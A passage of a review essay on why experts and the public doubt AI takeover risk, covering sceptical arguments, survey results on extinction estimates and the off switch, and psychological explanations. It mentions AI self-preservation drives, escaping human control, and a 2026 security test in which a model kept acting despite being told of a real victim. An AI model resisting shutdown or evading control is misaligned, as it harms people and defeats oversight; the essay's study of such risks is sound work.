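The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Suppose any one of ten mistakes would be enough to cause a disaster. Preventing nine of them would greatly improve human conduct but might still not prevent the disaster. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough, especially as humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence. They also point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely that at least one leading expert must be badly wrong about the risk,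 which is a reason to doubt human judgement.

The last premise fails for a more practical reason. People have to know which mistakes matter before they can prevent them, and they may learn that only by studying how AI could escape control. In the security tests of 2026, for example, leaving a connection open was a human error, but investigators had to examine the models' behaviour to discover that telling Mythos 5 about a real victim would not stop it. The frailty argument is a good reason to regulate companies and train their staff, but it doesn't make research on takeover unnecessary.

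### Danger from an AI that obeys

Nielsen agrees that people may be the main danger, and concludes that superintelligence would be dangerous even if it never went rogue. He asks his audience to imagine a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent system for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, recruited trained scientists around 1990, and police later found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill millions. The cult lacked the competence to use the sarin on that scale, but a superintelligence could give such a group that competence.

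Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that one exists. If this hypothesis is true, the danger comes from the power that AI provides, whether humans or machines use it. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can remove the restrictions or build a system without them.

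Nielsen thinks the fame of the rogue AI scenario has led many people to mistakenly dismiss all existential risk from AI. They are used to technology that people control, so they find a rogue machine implausible and look no further. He gives the example of Steven Pinker, who he says is otherwise quite sympathetic to concern about existential risk but is irritated by the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Nielsen is drawing on his own experience of such arguments, so he can't say how common this pattern is. The reasoning is mistaken however common it is, because an AI that obeys people could still be dangerous if they give it harmful orders.

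Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that societies deal with dangers as they appear. Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer, and they could use AI to help screen orders for synthetic DNA and watch for cults. He accepts that this will work for most problems in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up with sudden advances. He also admits that nobody can prove whether a recipe for ruin exists. An acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and neither could persuade the other.

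His argument also implies that people who work on keeping AI under control may bring the dangerous knowledge sooner, because making AI more obedient makes it easier to sell. Marcus similarly accuses these people of strengthening the companies they fear.

### Ranking a risk and dismissing it

A person can accept that loss of control is a risk and still rank it below bias or surveillance, either because the present harms are certain or because money spent on them does more good. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%. The question covered only the years to 2030, so an expert who expected superintelligence in 2040 could have given the same answers.

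In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Airlines have about one serious accident in ten million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might end the species. The sceptics in the study that Ezra Karger described put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, ten thousand times higher. Risk per flight and risk over a century are hardly comparable, but the gap is large enough to allow for a good deal of imprecision.

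Bareis and colleagues distrust all such figures because a number makes speculation look objective. Price answers that engineers and managers often have to work with rough and disputed estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real rate was nearer one in 100. Uncertainty about a risk estimate also doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

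Price's rule requires people to keep watching a danger but doesn't specify how much they should spend on it. A critic could accept the rule and still think that AI takeover gets too many headlines. The House of Lords committee that examined language models took roughly this position. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but added that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

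The view that other harms deserve the attention becomes a dismissal when it depends on the risk of losing control of AI being close to zero. Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that attention to existential threats took the focus away from things that matter now. In the same answer she called the threat "very unlikely and speculative", and said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Evidence about how AI systems behave could therefore change her priorities, which rest partly on that belief.

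Other critics of the industry don't rely on that belief. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why anyone would give "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future. A reader who agrees could support strict limits on AI companies without deciding how likely a takeover is.

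## What surveys show about who doubts what

The sceptics quoted so far write columns, give talks or run laboratories, and their reasons may not be typical. Surveys of researchers and the public give a better idea of how common each doubt is and whether people tend to hold one or several. They also show how much answers can depend on a question's wording.

### What 111 AI experts agreed with

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked AI experts whether they agreed with common objections. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme he belonged to. Of the 111 participants, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked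 in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

Field turned the nine most common objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers into statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table sorts eight of the statements by the doubt they express or contradict, and gives each group's average rating. It leaves out the ninth, on whether AIs might deserve moral concern, because it has little to do with loss of control.

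| Doubt | Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Against capability doubt | Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Vulnerability | We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Motivation | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
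| Against motivation doubt | Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Priority | Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Against priority doubt | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Any of the four | Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

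None of the doubts has majority support. The most popular sceptical statement, that the risks are overstated, is also the least informative, because people could agree with it for any of the reasons in the rows above. Field lists "too far away" under priorities, but it is a capability doubt, because the reason for not worrying is distance. He published the results in 2025, before AI's successes in mathematics in 2026, so the two figures on capability are probably the most out of date.

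In the sample, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can hold both views consistently, and the House of Lords committee on language models took much the same position.

Safety researchers differ sharply from the other respondents on whether people could just turn an AI off and whether the risks are overstated, but much less on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. That would suggest the groups disagree more about whether people could stop a dangerous AI than about whether it would resist. But every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. The survey's response rate was also low, and Field thinks people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.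 If so, doubt is more common among experts than his figures show.

### Tools and agents

The answers tended to fall into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals, that the risks were overstated, and that people could always turn AIs off. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the second cluster expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned. Participants who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about always being able to turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI rated it 1.8.

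In principle, doubts about motivation and vulnerability are independent. Someone could expect AI to want power, for example, and still trust the off switch. But both doubts come naturally to people who think of AI as ordinary software, which has no wishes and stops when someone closes the program. If many sceptics think of AI this way, an argument against one doubt may not move them much, because they would still have a reason for the other.

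But Field's two "world views" are only tendencies, and many people must hold some beliefs from each. He counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

The "tool" group also knew less about AI safety ideas. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the other participants. This correlation does not show whether learning the ideas makes people worry or worrying leads people to learn them.

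Of the experts Field surveyed, 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field overstates their unfamiliarity in his abstract, where he writes that only 21% had heard of it. Many seem to accept something like the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

Field also tested whether a short reading would change participants' minds. He randomly assigned each of them one of four passages, then had them rate the statements again. Three passages were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant,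 and the warnings did not clearly shift opinions more than the article did.

Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed small or medium effects. Readers liked Russell's passage best. Among those who explained what had put them off, one complained of a naive extrapolation from a graph, noting that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length in physics.

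### One question, several answers

The best-known figures on what AI researchers expect come from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each participant saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the three groups' answers come from the wording or from chance.

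| What the question named as the cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. But researchers gave it a higher probability, as they had in 2022. An outcome may seem more believable when the question supplies a cause. Some respondents may also have assumed that people couldn't control AI, and estimated only how likely catastrophe would then be. The median was twice as high, but this exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The means differ by about three points, which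 is still more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size.

The answer format matters at least as much. AI Impacts also asked participants to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that outperform people at every task) would exist, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The average for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. The direct question about extinction averaged 16.2%, even though it didn't ask participants to assume such machines would exist. That assumption should raise the figure, so having to assign probability to good outcomes as well probably lowered it.

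Estimates of when such machines will arrive depend just as much on how the question is asked. Researchers who gave a probability for each of several fixed dates put a 50% chance of arrival 34 years away, while those who gave a date for each of several fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. A journalist could use the same survey to report that experts think the danger is distant or that they think it is fairly close.

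Participants in the survey judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance, so doubt about motivation seems fairly common among researchers. There are also signs of doubt about priority. After reading a summary of the problem of getting AI to do what people want, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but participants did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Even so, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

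AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the 2023 figures still appear to be the latest it has published. Its *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, describes the 2024 results as "coming soon".

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He said the survey asked people to assume the existence of machines that not every researcher expects, so almost any answer could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions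 about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it.

Dietterich's point about assumptions is a fair criticism of careless reporting, but a question based on an assumption can still be useful. Someone who thinks such machines are impossible has no other way to say whether they would be dangerous. The extinction questions in the table don't include the assumption. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because naming a mechanism in the second version raised the estimates.

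AI Impacts has a good reply to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. But this last result supports Dietterich's other point. If people who have barely thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may often mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace herself says the numbers are rough estimates, useful mainly for disproving the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

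Survey answers can move a lot when several things change at once, as they did at a public event at Harvard. The organisers reused the general question but added "unimpeded" and gave people ranges to choose from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to come, which probably mattered more than the wording.

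### Thinking it possible and worrying about it most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked AI researchers to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI, instead of asking for probabilities. The team, at University College London, ran the survey in June and July 2024 with a full sample of 4,260 people, then sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use was the largest category, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. The alignment and control of AI made up 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, and disempowerment 1.0%.

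O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and take it to mean that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because a person who sees a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% is a share of people and AI Impacts' median of 5% is a probability, so the two figures do not conflict.

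The answers show that doubt about capability affects people's priorities. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who did not. Even among people who expect AGI, very few name loss of control as their main worry.

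Grace criticises the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which she puts at 4%, compared with 15% for her own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures for their survey are right, because 7.6% of the 99,516 researchers invited started it, but only about 4% ended up in the final sample.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers with the British public, using a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The two groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed far more about benefits. Among the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public, and 36% of the public did not think AI could improve people's lives at all. So you can't tell from someone's general pessimism about AI whether they worry about losing control of it.

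AI researchers may have become more cautious since 2023. That year, about 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys used different questions and samples, so this comparison is only suggestive.

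### Reasons in people's own words

The most direct evidence on why ordinary people dismiss the risk comes from a study of reactions to the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. An earlier survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The organisation's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed 1,101 more people and grouped the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with each reply able to fall under more than one.

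| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common doubt was about whether AI should be a priority, but the statement's wording encouraged this doubt by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote) and might have supported action on AI without it. Others named threats the statement doesn't mention, especially climate change. Younger people cited other priorities more often than older people did (43.3% vs. 27.8%).

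The replies that AI was not yet a threat resemble the reaction Carlsmith met in his audience. One person complained that Siri could not even reliably take down a text message. Rethink Priorities noticed that many respondents seemed to think AI's present weakness settled the matter, without saying why the danger could not grow or why people would have time to respond if it did. They may have had reasons they didn't write down.

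The remaining categories of reply do not always match a single doubt. The "Not capable" category included people who thought AI was too stupid to be dangerous and others who thought it had no emotions and so no reason to take over, which is a doubt about motivation. The "Control" category included people who believed AI could only do what somebody had programmed it to do, and one person who admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just shut the computer off.

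Of these people, 8.8% wrote that AI would stay under control, whereas 35% of Field's experts agreed that people could always turn it off. This difference doesn't show that experts trust the off switch more, because it is easier to agree with an objection on a list than to think of it unprompted, and people who write one sentence usually give one reason. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons. Someone who dislikes alarmist talk may give climate change as their reason, and would find another if climate change were solved.

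### What the polls say about losing control

In 2023 the American public seemed divided about whether people would stay in control of AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from that summer in which 57.2% agreed that "humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems" and 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. These add up to more than 100%, so some people apparently agreed with both statements. The two views are just about consistent, since people could use an AI they control to destroy themselves. But many people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, so single agree-or-disagree questions are a poor guide to what they believe.

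Later polls suggest widespread worry:

- In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News whether AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought this somewhat or very likely, and 53% said the same of AI destroying humanity.
- In September 2026 a Politico poll found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, as Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported.
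- Later that month, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. They worried much more about people using AI to harm others.
- In October 2026 about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

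The three polls from autumn 2026 followed a burst of publicity about the warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. That publicity cannot fully explain their results, because YouGov had found majorities a year earlier.

These figures may make dismissal of the risk look rarer than it is, because "somewhat likely" is a vague phrase and people give much more modest answers when they have to name a number. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that members of the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Yet 53% of YouGov's sample called it likely that AI would destroy humanity, a far larger disaster. The samples differ, and the YouGov question as reported had no deadline, but those differences can hardly explain the whole discrepancy. Experts put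 the chance of the smaller disaster at 62%, nearly twice the public's figure.

People who call extinction likely don't necessarily rank it high among their worries, either. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a study for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 American adults rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, the month of the YouGov poll. Misinformation ranked first, handing over more and more control to AI seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth. Like researchers, the public seems to grant that the worst could happen but worry more about something else. Still, the average concern about superintelligence was above "somewhat concerned", so its low rank doesn't mean that people dismissed it.

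People who were more concerned about one of the 16 problems tended to be more concerned about the others too. This is further evidence against the idea that worry about future AI crowds out worry about present harms, though some people may simply give high ratings to everything. Longer descriptions made almost no difference. Half the participants read a sentence about each concern, while the other half also read examples, which for superintelligence included the end of all life on Earth. The second group's ratings were 0.14 higher on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance. Wording seems to matter more when it changes what people have to estimate than when it only adds frightening detail.

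People can also want limits on AI without expecting it to take over. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent systems. A voter could take either position because they worry about jobs or electricity bills, or because they dislike technology companies.

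### How worried people would be if AI could take over

None of these surveys directly measures how concerned people would be if AI systems could already disempower humanity, and no published survey appears to do so.

Several surveys come close to asking people to suppose that an AI could overpower humans but has not yet acted. AI Impacts' question about high-level machine intelligence assumes that the machines exist, but not that they could overpower anyone. The Zurich experiments asked how great the impact of existential harm would be if it happened, which assumes that the AI has already acted.

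The closest recent measure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked experts for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were as follows:

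| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert puts the risk of such a catastrophe over the rest of the century five times as high when assuming rapid progress as when assuming slow progress, so expectations about capability matter a great deal. But even assuming rapid progress, the same expert sees a 90% chance of avoiding it. Doubt about capability can't explain that confidence, which perhaps comes from trust in human defences or in how AI will behave. The Institute also reports that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before so many people died. The figures leave out any takeover that kills fewer people, and the slow scenario allows AI to become far more capable after 2030, so the fivefold difference may understate how much capability matters.

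Asking how likely a takeover would be if AI were already capable of one would separate people whom the other surveys group together. Ann and Ben, who both put the whole scenario at 1%, would each answer 25%. Someone who rejects the scenario because they think of AI as a tool would still say close to zero. The question would also help interpret the public's answers, because a person who tells Quinnipiac that they are concerned about human survival may think a takeover is likely, or may only mean that it would be terrible.

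## Explanations from psychology and social position

Rethink Priorities warned that people may not know their real reasons for dismissing the risk. Several writers have proposed causes that those people would be unlikely to name, such as ignorance, fear and self-interest. Most of these writers are worried about AI and want to know why others are not. Many of their explanations come from general psychology, and hardly anyone has tested them on this question.

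### Not having met the arguments

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that many sceptics don't know the literature or have seen only weak versions of the arguments. He adds that being good at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where a building needs emergency exits.

The main evidence linking experts' views of the risk to their familiarity with AI safety concepts comes from Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Participants who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls the link strong, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

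Even that correlation may come largely from the few safety researchers in the sample, who made up about 9% of it. They presumably knew the term well, and they rated the statement about 1.7 points lower than academics did. On those assumptions, a rough calculation suggests that this group alone could produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

The safety researchers also affect Field's comparison of people who knew about scalable oversight with people who did not. Of those who knew about it, 15% thought that people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who did not. Leaving out the safety researchers would probably raise the 15% to a little over 20%. A gap would remain, but it would depend on the answers of fewer than twenty people who knew the concept.

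Worry may also lead people to read the literature, in which case the well-read would be more worried on average even if reading never changed anyone's mind. A sceptic could instead attribute concern to a lack of technical knowledge, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning.

Unfamiliarity with the subject is a poor explanation for disagreement among people who discuss it in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises. They then identified the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the basic disagreements. Claims about causes accounted for 40% of the disagreements and forecasts for 26%. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for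 instance, differed over whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Podcast guests are not typical, but most of their disagreement would probably remain if they were all given the same facts.

If unfamiliarity causes dismissal, people who have heard little about the subject should be less worried, and hearing the arguments should make them more worried. The Harvard event gives this mixed support. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant correlation between prior exposure and people's estimates before the talk. Afterwards, though, nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The speaker was a co-author of the study, and everyone had chosen to attend. Experiments that randomly assign people to hear the arguments are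 a better test, and Field's own small experiment found no clear effect.

### Death, growth curves and films

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people avoid the subject of losing control of AI because it reminds them that they will die. The paper bases this on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they dismiss whatever prompted the reminder.

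The evidence for terror management theory is in some doubt. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings with 2,220 participants and failed. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some of the effects are real but that many may be spurious.

There is little direct evidence about AI. *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety* (Ermut, 2024), a master's thesis, found no significant relationship between people's attitudes to AI and their anxieties about existence. *Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era* (Zhou, 2026) proposes that anxious people rely more on defences such as denial, but the conference abstract gives no results.

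Trippenbach and colleagues also mention a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and helped mobilise the public. They reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, but it implies that the obstacle is lack of experience rather than fear of death.

Poor intuition for exponential growth is a better-supported explanation. People tend to underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion. The University of Kansas's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* reports experiments by Nathan Meikle in which this bias led people to underestimate AI capabilities.

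Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in 2021 they expected the best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

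But a test score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing exponentially, and forecasters may have underestimated it for some other reason. Researchers also dispute whether AI's abilities grow exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth was already over. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up by the autumn is evidence against this, though they offered the curve mainly to show how fragile such forecasts are. In any case, a poor feel for exponential growth could at most explain doubts about AI's capabilities, not why superforecasters expect rapid progress and remain optimistic.

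Science fiction may make the idea of losing control of AI seem absurd even to people who accept the argument for it. A commenter on the forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* found the arguments fairly convincing and had no coherent objection, "but the conclusion just sounded silly". The commenter used to respond to the arguments by saying that people in the 1800s had expected electricity to raise the dead. Only 2.9% of the Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement mentioned science fiction, but people who react like this commenter might well give a more respectable reason.

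Films could also have the opposite effect and make the idea of machines taking over easier to believe, by giving people a ready picture of it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### Careers, reputations and leaving it to others

Bengio describes some of these pressures from his own experience in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he understood the argument about losing control of AI but did not take in what it meant for him and his career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. He found it painful to accept that work he had thought beneficial might be very destructive.

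His account shows how a career can make an idea unwelcome, but it doesn't show that his career kept him from believing it. At the time he also thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, which is an ordinary reason not to worry. He lowered his estimate to between 5 and 20 years because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that evidence alone could have changed his mind about the risk.

Yampolskiy stresses financial motives as well as pride, and compares AI companies to tobacco firms. If he is right, people in industry should be especially dismissive. In Field's survey, they agreed slightly more than academics did that the risks are overstated. But they were less inclined to say that safety work wastes time, contrary to what self-interest would suggest. Only about 14 people in the sample worked in industry, so neither difference is strong evidence.

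People can also build something they fear without denying the danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the cynical explanation that developers expect somebody else to build superintelligence if they don't, so they might as well get rich first.

Worry about reputation affects what people admit as well as what they think. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a post by a former full-time academic, says that as late as 2018 it was extremely hard to get academics to acknowledge the risk jointly, because they feared looking weird. Some of the rise in expert concern since then may therefore come from experts voicing concerns they already had.

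People can believe the risk is real but not act on it because they trust someone else to deal with it. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists "smart people in charge" among the comforting beliefs that the risk threatens, but gives no data on how many people hold it. Bengio describes a similar attitude when he says he was glad that some people studied AI safety and was content to carry on with his own research. Some researchers interviewed in 2022 also said that others were dealing with the problem.

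### When the argument persuades but doesn't feel real

When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how he later came to accept the argument without feeling afraid. When he thought of nuclear war, he pictured burning cities, but he could not picture an AI catastrophe. A colleague answered "whirling knives" when he asked how to imagine one.

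Carlsmith at first took his lack of fear as a sign that the argument for AI risk might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, partly because feelings lag behind knowledge in other cases too. Everyone knows they will die, but a patient whose scans show a fatal illness may still feel that they have learned something. Similarly, Carlsmith expected language models to improve quickly, but the new ones still startled him.

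Anyone who foresees being more worried later should already be somewhat more worried now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a sceptic puts the risk at 1% but sees a 30% chance that some future model will raise their estimate to 10%, that possibility alone contributes 3% to the average, so 1% is too low. In general, nobody should see more than a one-in-ten chance that their estimate will rise tenfold. Ann's estimate rose eighteenfold after new evidence, which is consistent only if she had given that evidence at most a one-in-eighteen chance of appearing.

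Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own report. His estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 assumed a 65% chance that people would build the relevant systems. This implied that if the systems were built, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than that confidence suggested.

However, how someone expects to feel later isn't always a good guide to risk. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once the plane takes off. That person shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more evidence, and he says that if the machines end up seeming less frightening, he should trust that reaction too. He calls this a judgement call. He and Bengio both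 became worried, so their accounts can't show how often a person's calm is justified.

### Explaining worry in the same way

Each explanation so far for why people dismiss the risk has a counterpart for why others worry about it. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, Beth, a former believer, traces her concern to three habits of thought. She writes that her background in mathematics and computer science already gave her good prospects of money and respect, so all she still wanted was "cosmic significance", which saving the world would provide.

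She also blames language. She argues that people trust a "self-driving" car as they would a cab driver, but would trust a "pre-driven" car, whose rules engineers wrote in advance, only as they trust a bridge. When she rewrote arguments about AI risk without words that imply agency, she no longer found any of them convincing.

Finally, people write probabilities as percentages, so a number with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd even if it is right. But Beth's correction may go too far. She thinks there is a good argument that AI safety work has less than a 10<sup>−50</sup> chance of being effective, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure. Her translation test, which removes the language of agency, is also doubtful for systems that plan and act, because it may remove what is in dispute.

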